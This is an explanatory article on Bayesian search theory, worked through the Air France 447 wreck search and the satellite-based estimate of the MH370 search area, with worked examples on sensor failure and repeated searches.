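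This prior puts 42 percent of the total probability within 20 nautical miles of the last position, a quarter of the circle's area, even without counting the drift scenario's contribution.

### Four empty searches

Metron then updated the prior four times. The last column of the table gives the cumulative chance of success for the underwater searches, from *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, a 2011 conference paper by Stone, Keller and colleagues.

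| Empty search | Detection probability where searched | Remaining weight, before rescaling | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, 1–6 June 2009 | at most 0.30 | at least 0.70 | |
| Beacons, June–July 2009 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

To account for the failed surface search, Stone and colleagues simulated debris drifting from each possible crash site for six days and checked how close each search aircraft had come to it. They assumed that the debris was as easy to see as a four-man raft, about the size of the galley that ships recovered on the sixth day. Under these assumptions, the searchers were unlikely to have seen nothing for almost six days. Stone and colleagues concluded that some unknown factor had probably spoiled the search, and gave a probability of 0.7 that it had been ineffective. If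 q is the chance that an effective search would have missed debris from a given site, the chance of a miss becomes 0.7 + 0.3q. So even a site from which an effective search would certainly have found debris keeps 70 percent of its weight.

In the 2011 paper, Stone and colleagues describe a cruder version of this step, in which they blended 30 percent of the map updated for the surface search with 70 percent of the map from the two flight scenarios. This removes most of the drift scenario and leaves the 70–30 split unchanged, although six days without a find are evidence that the search was ineffective. If an effective search would have missed the debris one time in five, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the search was ineffective from 70 to 92 percent.

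**The beacon search.** Metron estimated that a hydrophone passing within 1,730 meters of a working beacon had a 0.9 chance of detecting it, and that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survive independently, both work with probability 0.64 and exactly one works with probability 0.32. The chance of detecting at least one is then

0.99 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.92

If the two beacons survive or fail together, the chance of detection is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both were in the rear of the aircraft, one inside the pressurized section and the other behind it, so it was not obvious whether to treat their survival as independent. Metron gave a weight of 0.25 to independence and 0.75 to their surviving or failing together, which makes the chance 0.77.

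The 0.8 figure for beacon survival was partly a guess. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had based it on survival data from earlier crashes. But Stone (2011), in *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, recalled that those data showed the beacons to be highly reliable, with a very low probability that both would fail, and that the team allowed for failure anyway.

Metron gave both sonar searches a detection probability of 0.9, which it considered conservative. The sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums, so it was unlikely to have missed a field of aircraft debris. The 2011 paper gives lower values for small areas of difficult terrain, down to 0.1 on some ridges.

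On Metron's map, the August 2009 sonar search raised the running total from 0.41 to 0.45, which means it had about a 7 percent chance of success, given that the beacon search had failed. The 2010 sonar search had about a 24 percent chance. Anyone who believed in the 95 percent rectangle would have given a search of it with the same sonar at least an 85 percent chance of success. Metron had an advantage, though, because it chose its weights after the rectangle had turned out to be empty.

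### The second map

The map the analysts had set out to make included all four searches and allowed for some chance that the beacons had failed. They still had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed both had been silent. The hydrophones could not have detected silent beacons, so the second map leaves out the beacon search. This lowers the running total from 0.58 to 0.29, which means half of the apparent progress had depended on the beacons.

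The effect was greatest around the last known position, where the prior was highest and the tugs' beacon search had been most thorough. In a rough calculation using only the two flight scenarios, the place where the wreck lay was initially about ten times as probable, per square mile, as a place 30 nautical miles from the last known position. After the beacon search found nothing, it was only 2.3 times as probable, assuming the search had not covered the outer place. On the second map, the ratio returns to ten.

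The first map may have lowered the probability at the wreck's position further than this. From the distances the BEA gives, the wreck lay about 1,050 meters from one hydrophone line and 1,620 meters from the next, so it was within the 1,730-meter range of both. Stone and colleagues write that they multiplied a particle's chance of a miss by 0.23 when a path came within range. If they treated each line as a separate path, they applied the factor there twice, which leaves 5 percent of the weight and makes the wreck's position only half as probable as the outer place. A second pass over a dead beacon should hardly have counted. Stone and colleagues later wrote that it would have been better to calculate beacon failure and wreck location jointly.

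### A week in 2011

The ship Alucia began searching on 25 March 2011 with three Remus vehicles, starting near the center of the circle. On 2 April, sonar data from the eighteenth mission showed a cluster of echoes about 600 meters long and 200 meters wide. Photographs taken the next day showed an engine, landing gear, and parts of a wing and fuselage. The wreck lay on a flat plain 3,900 meters down, north-northeast of the last position.

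This was inside the area the tugs had covered. On 22 and 23 June 2009, a hydrophone passed about 2,350 and then 2,000 meters from the wreck, in a straight line through the water, and each time it stayed within 2,500 meters for half an hour. The beacons' batteries should have lasted at least another week.

In May 2011 a remotely operated vehicle recovered both flight recorders. The voice recorder still had its beacon attached, but the other recorder's beacon has never been found. Stone and colleagues report that the recovered beacon gave no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery, which they take to mean that the crash had damaged both beacons. The BEA, however, describes the signal as "not nominal" even with a new battery, and calls the test inconclusive because, after the beacons had spent two years on the seabed, nobody could tell what condition they had been in just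 after the crash. The hydrophone systems also kept no recordings of the raw sound, so nobody can check for a faint pulse. Both beacons probably failed, but the evidence doesn't rule out a weak signal that the operators missed.

### Which map did the BEA use?

In 2014 Stone and colleagues wrote that the BEA had planned the successful search with the first map, which was based on a detection probability of 0.77 for the beacon search. A year later Keller, a co-author, told a conference that the BEA had chosen the second map and searched near the last known position. These accounts conflict unless the BEA used both maps together.

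Most of the other evidence favors Keller. Metron's report to the BEA came out on 20 January 2011. Two weeks later, Hyperveloce mentioned that the report contained maps for the coming search, so the bureau had more than one to choose from. The BEA's history reproduces only the map that assumes silent beacons, and states that the bureau took this possibility into account in its new strategy. Metron's web page *Finding the Lost Flight* also describes the new map as based on the possibility that neither beacon ever transmitted.

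But the BEA planned to search systematically outward from the center of the circle, leaving out everything sonar had already covered, rather than follow either map cell by cell. According to the note that TW 843 reposted, the ships were to continue until they had covered all of the remaining 10,000 square kilometers, and Metron's study ranked the areas within that. Stone wrote in 2011 that both maps showed a high probability near the center. The BEA probably did prefer the second map, and the sentence in the 2014 paper is probably a slip, but the first map could also have justified starting where the Alucia did.

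### Would Bayesian planning have saved a year?

Stone and colleagues claim at the end of their 2014 paper that not using a Bayesian approach to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to one year. Keller repeated the claim in 2015 and blamed the drift group's "ad-hoc methods."

In 2010 the ships covered about 120 square kilometers a day. If they had started at the last known position and worked outward at that pace, they would have searched as far out as the wreck in about four days, by early April 2010. Evidence for starting there existed almost six months before the ships sailed, since Metron cites a Russian briefing dated October 2009 for the study of the nine accidents. The drift group's rectangle did not account for this evidence, but a Bayesian prior could easily have included it as another scenario.

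The statistician Alan Welsh was not convinced that the technique made the difference. In *Discussion*, a comment published alongside the paper, Welsh (2014) points out that the earlier searches also used information and assumptions, and that differences in these may matter more than any difference in method. Welsh asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the information behind the rectangle would have led the search anywhere else.

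An analyst who correctly combined the drift estimate, the flight scenarios and the empty beacon search, and who believed the drift group's estimate of its own error, would probably still have sent the ships to the rectangle at first. By that error estimate, any place outside the rectangle was at most about a twelfth as probable as its center. The flight scenarios favored the wreck's position by a factor of about ten, but the empty beacon search had cut that to about two. Treating drift as a scenario with a weight of only 30 percent would not have changed the decision, because a scenario that concentrates its probability in such a small area still produces the highest peak on the map.

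The method could have made a difference in May 2010, once the rectangle had turned out to be empty. An update would have shifted most of the drift scenario's weight to the flight scenarios, and so toward the last known position. The BEA instead extended the search around the rectangle, then followed the Emeraude's false signals. By this reasoning, Bayesian planning might still have saved ten or eleven months by making better use of the failed search rather than avoiding it.

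The drift group's leader, Michel Ollitrault, identified nearly the same area as Metron by a different method. In the autumn of 2010, after rechecking the sonar images, Ollitrault accepted that the group's estimates of the crash site were wrong. But two of the methods agreed on where the debris had been on 3 June, and only the first two days of drift lacked nearby buoys. Ollitrault therefore kept the later part of the track and treated the currents of the first 46 hours as unknown. At a typical speed of 0.3 meters a second, debris could have come from anywhere within about 50 kilometers. Ollitrault used a simple physical model of how wind moves the surface layer to show that crash sites near the last known position were compatible with the data. Ollitrault and colleagues report that the resulting proposal, made in November 2010, was to search the parts of the circle of 20 nautical miles around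 the last position that had not already been covered. Metron's report came out two months later.

This supports Welsh. Ollitrault used no prior and no formula for failed searches, and a change of belief about how far to trust the currents led to the right area. The BEA had also come to doubt that anyone could trace debris back through those waters. In June 2010 it had a French Navy aircraft drop nine buoys over the area, and the eight that worked drifted erratically.

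The main difference between the 2010 and 2011 searches was where they took place, not the equipment they used. In an interview in Hydro International's *Lessons Learned From the AF447 Search*, Mike Purcell of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, whose team ran the Remus vehicles, did name the right equipment as the critical factor. The vehicles were good at the job, but three of them had also taken part in 2010. They had better software for following steep terrain in 2011, but they found the wreck on a flat plain.

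In 2011 the BEA planned to search all of the remaining 10,000 square kilometers, which would have taken about 83 days at the previous year's pace. Ships searching in a random order would have needed about half that time, on average, to reach the wreck. The BEA's ships started from the center and reached it in about eight days. By this estimate, the map's ranking saved roughly a month at sea, but the BEA would probably have found the wreck without the map because it had decided to search the whole circle.

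That decision depended on not treating the beacon search as proof that the center was empty. Welsh credits the people who used the tool, remarking that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed the area was already cleared and had built this into the prior. Stone's account supports this. The data on past crashes suggested that the beacons were reliable, but the team still made the second map.

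## How much should a possible sensor failure weaken an empty search?

For their first map of the Air France search, Metron's analysts included the chance of beacon failure in a single detection probability, and for the second they assumed that both beacons had failed. Stone and colleagues later preferred a joint calculation of where the wreck is and whether the beacons failed. This needs only a small table, and Metron's published figures are enough to estimate how much weight to give the second map.

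### Two unknowns at once

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A beacon search covers places that hold 0.6 of the prior probability. The beacons are silent with probability 0.2, wherever the wreck is. If they work, a hydrophone passing within range detects them with probability 0.9. The wreck is either inside or outside the covered area, and the beacons are either working or silent, which gives four possibilities. The prior for each is the product of the two probabilities. For example, the prior for a wreck in the covered area with silent beacons is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

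The searchers hear nothing. Of the four possibilities, only a wreck in the covered area with working beacons made that unlikely, so its weight falls from 0.48 to 0.048. The other three keep their weights. The searchers then use a sonar with a detection probability of 0.9 to search the area the hydrophones did not cover. They sweep half of that area (by probability), then the other half, and find nothing either time.

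| | Prior | After beacon search | After sonar, first half | After sonar, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered area, beacons work | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Covered area, beacons silent | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Elsewhere, beacons work | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| Elsewhere, beacons silent | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1 | 0.568 | 0.388 | 0.208 |
| **Chance the wreck is in the covered area** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
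| **Chance the beacons are silent** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The last two rows come from adding the relevant weights and dividing by the total. After the beacon search, the covered area has a probability of (0.048 + 0.120) / 0.568 = 0.30, and silent beacons have a probability of (0.120 + 0.080) / 0.568 = 0.35.

Nobody has gone back to the area the hydrophones covered, which once looked clear, but it is now more likely to contain the wreck than it was at the start because sonar sweeps elsewhere have found nothing. Those empty sweeps also make it more likely that the beacons are silent, even though the sonar did not test them. The wreck is now probably in the area the hydrophones covered, and the most likely reason they missed it is that the beacons had failed.

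The probability for the covered area ends up above its prior of 0.6 because that area got the weaker search. Allowing for silent beacons, the hydrophones had a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of finding a wreck within range, against 0.9 for the sonar. If the searches had been equally good everywhere, the probability would have returned to 0.6.

An analyst who used 0.72 as a single detection probability and ignored the state of the beacons would get the same figures for the wreck's location, since 0.6 × 0.28 is also 0.168. Metron's method for its first map was therefore sound for places searched once, but it gives wrong results when searchers pass the same place again. It also cannot take account of later news about the beacons. In the example, proof that they had been silent would raise the covered area's probability from 0.81 to 0.94, and proof that they had worked would lower it to 0.60.

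The Air France wreck lay within range of two hydrophone lines, and its location would keep only 5 percent of its weight if the lines were treated as independent searches. On Metron's assumptions, the chance that both beacons were dead was 0.04 if they failed independently and 0.2 if they failed together, or 0.16 after weighting the two cases. Beacons that were dead on the first pass were also dead on the second, so a calculation that tracks their state leaves the location with 17 percent of its weight. The location is then 1.7 times as probable as a place 30 nautical miles from the last known position, instead of half as probable.

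The running totals that Stone and colleagues published in 2011 also give a rough probability that the beacons were silent. If they were, the underwater searches had a 71 percent chance of finding nothing. Averaged over silent and working beacons, the chance was 42 percent. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing raises the probability of silent beacons from 0.16 to 0.16 × 0.71 / 0.42 = 0.27. This may be a little high, because any double counting would have made the 42 percent too small.

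By Metron's own numbers, then, the second map deserved a weight of about 0.27. That is well below the 0.62 in the example, partly because sonar had covered at most half of the circle, which left many other places where the wreck could be. The BEA probably gave the second map much more weight. As far as anyone can tell, the BEA was right about the beacons, but one success is little evidence that 0.27 was too low.

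### More sweeps of the same kind

The table gives the chance that the searchers have missed the wreck if they have towed the hydrophone past it several times.

| Beacon sweeps | If misses are independent | If the beacons may be silent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Any number | approaches 0 | never below 0.20 |

The middle column multiplies 0.28 by itself once for each additional sweep. The last column is 0.2 for silent beacons plus 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ for working beacons that the crew missed n times. Repeated sweeps shrink only the second term. If the first sweep fails, the second has a 26 percent chance of success, and if that fails too, the third has a 3 or 4 percent chance.

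One sonar sweep after the first beacon sweep would cut the chance of a miss to 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028, nearly as low as three independent beacon sweeps would bring it. Even a bad sonar that finds the wreck only 30 percent of the time would cut it to 0.196, lower than any number of further beacon sweeps could.

The second sensor has to be able to work when the first one fails. In June 2009 the searchers listened with two towed hydrophones, a nuclear submarine's sonar interceptor, and a repeater hung on a cable below a research ship. The instruments were very different, but all of them depended on the same two beacons, so none could have found the wreck if both beacons had failed. According to the BEA, the acoustic search covered about 22,000 square kilometers, or 76 percent of the original target. To plan the next phase, the bureau then rated each instrument's reliability square by square, assuming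 that the beacons worked. In the example, that assumption would have lowered the probability for the covered area to 0.13 after the beacon search, when it should have been 0.30.

### Objects that are hard to find every time

A dead beacon is an extreme case. More often, an object has some lasting property, unknown to the searchers, that makes it easier or harder to detect on every pass. Wettergren and Baylog (2010), in *Modeling Sequential Searches with Ancillary Target Dependencies*, a paper from the U.S. Navy's undersea warfare center in Rhode Island, give a general way to calculate the effect. They write the detection probability on each pass as an average, d, plus a deviation that depends on the hidden property. The deviations average out to zero over all the values the property might have. The chance of missing the object on two passes is then

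(1 − d)² + the average of (deviation on pass 1 × deviation on pass 2)

The first term is the usual estimate for independent passes. If the two passes are identical, the second term is the variance of the detection probability, which is never negative. For the illustrative beacons, d is 0.72, and the deviation is +0.18 if they work and −0.72 if they don't. Adding the variance of 0.13 to 0.28² gives 0.21, as in the table.

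Wettergren and Baylog prove that another identical pass never adds more than the independent estimate. Their proof wrongly assumes that if the deviations average zero, so do their cubes and other odd powers. This fails for a beacon that is silent one time in five. The theorem is true anyway, because the objects still missing after several passes are disproportionately the ones that are hard to detect, so the next pass is less likely than average to succeed.

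In one of their examples, the object is equally likely to be any of three types, and the average detection probability is 0.5. The percentages below follow from their model.

| Detection probability by type | Found after 3 passes | Found after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 81.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 67.3% | 88.1% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 62.5% | 66.7% |

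A search planner who knew only the average would expect an 87.5 percent chance of detection after three passes in every row. In the third row, reaching that chance takes twenty passes. In the last row, the chance never exceeds two-thirds, because the sensor cannot detect one of the types.

Dependence between passes can also help. The chance of detecting an object, especially a long, thin one, may depend on the angle between it and the searcher's track. In their model, if the detection probability swings between 0 and 1 around an average of 0.5 as the angle changes, two passes on the same heading find the object 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for independent passes and 87.5 percent for passes at right angles. A second pass at right angles is most likely to detect the objects that the first was most likely to miss. In a simulated search with two vessels, a plan in which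 both turned through a right angle before searching the area the other had covered clearly beat one in which they kept their headings.

The operators of the underwater vehicles did something similar in 2010. Stone and colleagues report that the vehicles' tracks were close enough together to cover almost everything twice, and that the sonar imaged most ridges from both sides. A ridge can hide a wreck from a sonar on its other side, however many times the sonar passes. The vehicles also covered the patches on two steep slopes where the towed sonar had returned uninterpretable echoes. But approaching from a new direction would not have helped searchers hear a dead beacon, because it emits no sound.

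### Can any belief survive?

Searchers convinced that the wreck is in the covered area could use possible sensor failure to avoid ever admitting that they are wrong. They could blame the beacons after the first empty search, the sonar after the second, and the weather after that.

In the example, this excuse has a limited effect because the probability of silent beacons was set at 0.2 before anyone listened. The odds on the covered area still fell from 3 to 2 in favor to about 5 to 2 against. If searchers could choose the failure probability afterward, they could set it at 0.9, and the probability of the covered area would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58. Searchers should therefore base the failure probability on evidence other than the empty search and set it before they know the result. They can then use Bayes' rule to raise it if the search finds nothing.

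Searchers can also test whether silent beacons explain the empty search by sweeping the covered area with sonar. At the end of the example, this sweep has a 73 percent chance of finding the wreck. If it finds nothing, the probability that the wreck is in the covered area falls back from 0.81 to 0.30, and the probability that the beacons were silent falls from 0.62 to 0.35. By then the searches together would have had a 94 percent chance of finding the wreck, and the searchers should ask whether it is on the map at all.

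The Air France analysts did not follow this order for the surface search. To estimate the chance that aircraft would have missed the debris, Stone and colleagues treated every leg of every flight as independent and multiplied the chances of a miss. Twenty legs, each with a 10 percent chance of spotting the debris, would then all miss it only 12 percent of the time. But the legs had faults in common. If the estimated currents were wrong, for example, many flights could have searched the wrong water. Because the calculation ignored such shared faults, nearly six days without a find looked so improbable that the team added its 0.7 chance of an ineffective search.

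The team chose that figure because the search had failed, then used it to calculate what the failure meant, which counts the failure twice. Suppose an effective search would have missed the debris one time in five. An analyst who ended up 70 percent sure that the search had been ineffective must have started at about 32 percent. The update should use that lower figure. A site from which an effective search would certainly have found debris then keeps 32 percent of its weight, whereas the team let it keep at least 70 percent. The team was right to suspect a common failure, but made the search look less informative than it was.

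According to Keller, the team also waited until its last update to consider the consequences of both beacons failing, more than a year after the hydrophones had detected no signal. In this case, though, there was other evidence about the chance of failure.

### Where a failure probability can come from

Metron's report to the BEA included a table of 27 crashes at sea. Five of the aircraft's 52 beacons failed, so 90 percent survived, compared with the 80 percent the team assumed. At most two of the 25 aircraft with two beacons can have lost both. That is 8 percent, half the 16 percent that Metron's assumptions imply. The failed beacons included those of a South African Airways flight, where a fire on board was probably the shared cause.

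Records like these probably make beacons look too reliable. Searchers had recovered at least one recorder from each of the 27 crashes, and they are less likely to recover recorders whose beacons are silent. American accident investigators once tested more than 800 beacons and found that impact or fire had destroyed about ten, and that only two of the others didn't work. But those beacons all came from recorders that had been found, so the statistics may leave out missing aircraft whose beacons failed.

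The 2011 paper by Stone and colleagues instead bases the 80 percent figure on the condition of the wreckage that ships had recovered. This is a good kind of evidence because badly broken debris suggests a violent impact whether or not anyone hears a beacon. But Stone recalled that the team made the allowance in spite of the crash data, so it was at least partly a judgment.

Searchers can also test their own equipment. The towed hydrophones passed tests on site. The BEA regretted using other instruments that nobody had first tested on beacon signals. While the submarine Emeraude was searching, the French Navy ran tests in the Mediterranean with a vessel of the same type and found better settings. The new settings extended the detection range from 2,000 to about 3,200 meters, but only for the last ten days of a month-long search. Tests of the repeater led the searchers to limit its range to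 400 meters.

Searchers could run a more demanding test by lowering a working beacon to the seabed, hiding its position from the operators, and counting how often the operators detect it. Supporting a high detection probability takes many successes. An instrument with a true probability of 0.9 would detect the beacon in ten trials in a row about a third of the time, and searchers would need 29 successes without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the probability is above 0.9. The test doesn't show whether the beacons on the lost aircraft survived, so in the example it would support the 0.9 but leave the 0.2 unchanged.

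Sonar crews can check their equipment by the other objects it detects. Stone and colleagues took the oil drums found in the August 2009 search, and many other small objects found in the 2010 search, as confirmation that the equipment was working. A dead or badly adjusted sonar would not have shown an oil drum, so each find makes a common failure less likely, at least for that part of the search. The hydrophone crews had no such check. On an empty stretch of seabed, a working hydrophone and one too insensitive to pick up a beacon give the same result.

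Analysts can't calculate a detection probability from the drums found alone, because nobody knows how many drums the sonar passed over and missed. Where two passes cover the same ground, they can estimate it from the share of objects seen on one pass that also appear on the other. But that estimate is too high if some objects are always hard to see. In the most extreme of Wettergren and Baylog's cases, with detection probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, this method would give 0.83 when the true average is 0.5. Objects with a detection probability of 0 never appear on either pass, so they are left out of the count.

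The Air France team therefore needed protection against errors that its checks could not reveal, and its cap of 0.9 on every sensor's estimated detection probability provided some. If an operator claims a 99 percent chance of detection and the analysts believe it, one empty pass leaves a place with a hundredth of its weight. With the cap, the place keeps a tenth, so searchers would return to it much sooner if the other places turned out to be empty.

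However, capping the detection probability of each pass doesn't limit the combined effect of several passes. Two passes with a detection probability of 0.9, treated as independent, leave a hundredth of the original weight. If the analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that the sonar cannot detect the wreck at all in some kinds of terrain, a place with that terrain should keep at least a twentieth of its original weight, however many times the same sonar searches it.

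## How was the MH370 search area calculated?

The search for Air France 447 started with a GPS position from at most 280 seconds before the crash. Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, flew for about six hours after the last radar contact without reporting its position. Investigators had to infer its route from a few automatic messages it exchanged with a satellite.

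The flight left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:42 UTC on 7 March 2014. The crew last spoke by radio at 17:19, and two minutes later the aircraft disappeared from air traffic control screens. Malaysian military radar showed it turning back across Malaysia and then flying northwest up the Strait of Malacca, where the radar last detected it at 18:22.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had to decide where to search the seabed. Its June 2014 report, *MH370*, lists the later contacts. Investigators call each completed exchange a handshake.

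| Time (UTC) | Contact | Timing | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25–18:28 | Aircraft logs on to the satellite network (1st handshake) | yes | usable from 18:28 |
| 18:39 | Unanswered phone call from the ground | no | yes |
| 19:41, 20:41, 21:41, 22:41 | Hourly checks by the ground station (2nd to 5th) | yes | yes |
| 23:14 | Unanswered phone call | no | yes |
| 00:11 | Check by the ground station (6th) | yes | yes |
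| 00:19 | Aircraft logs on again (7th) | yes | doubtful |
| 01:16 | Check by the ground station, no reply | no | no |

### Distance from timing

The network gives each message from an aircraft a time slot, calculated as if the aircraft were directly below the satellite. If the aircraft is farther away, the message arrives late by an amount called the burst timing offset, or BTO. The ground station in Perth recorded the BTO only because the satellite's operator had suggested doing so after the Air France crash.

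The signal travels from the satellite to the aircraft and back, so each extra microsecond of delay means the aircraft is another 150 meters away. All the points on the Earth's surface at the same distance from the satellite form a circle. The circle for the last handshake has a radius of almost 5,000 km, measured along the surface from a point on the equator in the Indian Ocean.

In *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370*, five scientists at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (Davey, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) analyzed these measurements. They estimated the timing errors from 20 earlier flights of the same aircraft. For the most common type of message, the errors had a standard deviation of 29 microseconds, or about 5.6 km on the ground near the last circle.

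With its limited speed and fuel, the aircraft could have reached only an arc of each circle. The seventh arc corresponds to the log-on at 00:19. An aircraft rarely logs on in mid-flight, and the ATSB concluded that the satellite terminal had probably lost power and restarted. By then the aircraft had been flying for 7 hours and 38 minutes, and its fuel was probably running out. When both engines stop, an auxiliary generator starts automatically and takes about a minute to supply power. The terminal then takes another 2 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the log-on stage. If the power loss was due to lack of fuel, the second engine stopped about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the log-on message. The entertainment system had connected about 90 seconds after the 18:25 log-on, but it did not connect after the 00:19 log-on, perhaps because the auxiliary generator had also stopped.

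### Direction from frequency

The burst frequency offset, or BFO, is the difference between the frequency the ground station expected and the one it received. A signal's received frequency rises when its source moves toward the receiver and falls when it moves away, so the offset gives information about the aircraft's speed and direction.

The aircraft's terminal corrects for its own motion before transmitting, and a perfect correction would have removed most of this information. But the terminal calculates the correction as if the satellite were motionless above the equator, when it actually swings about 1.6 degrees north and south each day. This makes the correction slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on the aircraft's position and direction of flight. The correction also doesn't account for climbing or descending.

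In the remaining signal, investigators were interpreting differences of a few hertz in a transmission frequency of about 1.6 billion hertz. They also had to subtract an offset, or bias, introduced by the equipment. This bias was about 150 Hz before takeoff, but it can drift in flight. According to Davey and colleagues, a single frequency measurement determines the aircraft's speed only to within about 50 knots and its heading to within about 40 degrees (one standard deviation).

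### The first underwater zones

In June 2014 the ATSB combined the results of five analyses. Their best paths all crossed the seventh arc within a 450 km stretch. Changing the assumed frequency bias by 1 Hz moved the crossing point by about 100 km, so the ATSB allowed for an error of 5 Hz, or 500 km, at each end of that stretch.

That gave the search area a length along the arc but no width. An aircraft that ran out of fuel near the arc could have dived into the sea close by or glided for more than 100 nautical miles. The ATSB planned a first search of 60,000 square kilometers, so searching a wider band meant covering less of the arc.

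| Assumption about the descent | Width (nautical miles) | Length for 60,000 km² (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible glide, from 35,000 feet | 250 | 130 |
| Longest possible glide, from 29,000 feet | 190 | 191 |
| Glide of 60 nautical miles without turning back | 85 | 381 |
| No control, impact equally likely on both sides | 60 | 540 |
| No control, impact more likely in the direction of flight | 50 | 648 |
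| The same, with a smaller safety margin | 40 | 810 |

The bureau chose the 50-mile band, with 20 miles on the northwest side of the arc and 30 on the southeast. It assumed that nobody controlled the aircraft after the second engine stopped and that the aircraft therefore entered a spiral. The bureau based the distances largely on the accident study that Metron had used for Air France 447, including its limit of 20 nautical miles. It warned that this limit might not apply to an aircraft with an unconscious crew and no fuel.

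The evidence for an uncontrolled descent was weak. There had been no radio contact for seven hours and probably no large change of course for the last five, which resembled earlier accidents in which the crew had lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. But a conscious pilot who left the autopilot on and didn't use the radio would have produced the same evidence. The ATSB said it also assumed an uncontrolled descent "to define a search area of a practical size," and that the accident investigators need not make the same assumption.

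Keller compared the resulting zones with the Air France circle of 17,240 square kilometers.

| Zone | Latitudes on the arc | Width (nautical miles) | Area (km²) | Compared with the Air France circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 27.4–32.1°S | 50 | 60,000 | 3.5 times |
| Medium | 24.4–34.7°S | 90 | 240,000 | 14 times |
| Wide | 16.4–39°S | 200 | 1,120,000 | 65 times |

Of the three MH370 zones, the wide one is the fairest to compare with the Air France circle, because investigators were certain that the circle contained the wreck and only the wide zone covered the full range of possible crossing points and glides. At the pace of the 2010 Air France search, 120 square kilometers a day, ships would need 500 days to search the priority zone and over 25 years to search the wide one.

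### Simulating the flight

Davey and colleagues replaced the collection of best paths with a probability distribution. They simulated a very large number of possible flights, kept those that fit the satellite measurements, and counted how many ended in each area.

Each simulated flight starts near the aircraft's radar position at 18:02. The last radar detection was at 18:22, but the team didn't trust its exact position because the aircraft was so far from the radar. The flight gets a random speed between Mach 0.73 and 0.84 (73 to 84 percent of the speed of sound), roughly the range a 777 can sustain for hours. It follows one of five autopilot modes, such as a constant compass heading or a course toward a chosen point. Its speed and heading vary slightly around their settings, as they do on real flights, and a weather model supplies the wind.

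At random times the aircraft also turns by up to 180 degrees, changes speed, or changes altitude. Nobody knew how often to expect this on such an abnormal flight, so each simulated flight has its own average interval between changes of each kind, τ, anywhere from six minutes to ten hours. Half of the flights have a τ below one hour. The chance of making no turn in T hours is

e^(−T/τ)

Over six hours, that chance is about 1 in 400 if τ is one hour and 55 percent if τ is ten hours. The prior therefore includes both aircraft that keep changing course and aircraft that fly straight. Before the team used any satellite data, the simulated flights ended across a huge disk, with very few in the area that ships later searched.

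The team then weighted each flight by how well it fit the measurements. If eₖ is the difference between the k-th measurement and the value that the flight predicts, and σₖ is the standard deviation of that measurement's error, the weight is proportional to

Πₖ exp(−eₖ² / 2σₖ²)

A simulated flight that differs from one measurement by one standard deviation keeps 61 percent of its weight, and one that differs by three standard deviations keeps 1 percent. The Air France search used the same particle method, but here each particle is a whole flight. Very few random flights fit every measurement, so the program repeatedly split flights that fit well into several branches and dropped most of those that fit badly.

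The timing alone fit two groups of flights, one going north toward Asia and one going south. The frequencies ruled out the northern group. At 18:28 the frequency still matched a northwesterly course, but at 18:39 it matched only a southerly one, and northerly headings missed the measured value by more than ten standard deviations. So the aircraft had turned south during those 11 minutes.

Beyond that, the frequencies had almost no effect on the result. The team treated the bias as unknown, with a standard deviation of 25 Hz around its value before takeoff. In June 2014, a 1 Hz shift could move the answer by 100 km, but now the team could change the assumed frequency error without significantly moving the southern peak.

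The crossing point on the seventh arc now depended mainly on the timing and the model of flight. A faster aircraft covers more distance between handshakes, so it must cross the arcs at a shallower angle, which takes it farther south. The northern part of the distribution therefore came from the slower speeds in the allowed range and the southern part from the faster ones. If the team had allowed only speeds above Mach 0.8, the distribution would have been narrower and farther south.

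The best-fitting flights made few turns after the one to the south, because a series of random turns rarely reaches every arc at the right time. After weighting, 97 percent of the probability was on flights with a mean time between turns (τ) above one hour, compared with half before. But the timing doesn't show what the aircraft did between handshakes. If it had circled for a while, the arcs would look the same as for a slower, straighter flight, to which the model gives a much higher probability. And if the detour had cut its average speed to below Mach 0.73, the model would give very little weight to the place where it ended up.

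FlightGlobal reported the result as a 700 km section of the seventh arc. Davey and colleagues put the 100,000-square-kilometer search zone between about 33 and 39 degrees south. That zone doesn't overlap the priority zone of June 2014, and only its northern end falls within the medium zone. The agreement among the five earlier analyses was not good evidence that they were right, because they all used the same few measurements and similar values for the bias. They could all be wrong together, like the drift estimates for Air France.

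### Testing the method on known flights

Davey and colleagues tested the method on six ordinary flights whose positions they knew. Four were earlier flights of the missing aircraft, including its trip from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur on the day of the disappearance, and two were flights by other aircraft in the air at the same time as MH370. The team picked messages at random, about one an hour, to imitate the MH370 data. They did this ten times for each flight, for 60 tests in total.

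For each of the 60 tests, the team found the smallest region that held a given share of the probability and included the aircraft's true position. The true position was inside the 85 percent region in every test. If the stated probabilities had been exactly right, it should have been outside that region in about nine tests. The team concluded that its distribution was slightly too wide, which it preferred to one that was too narrow.

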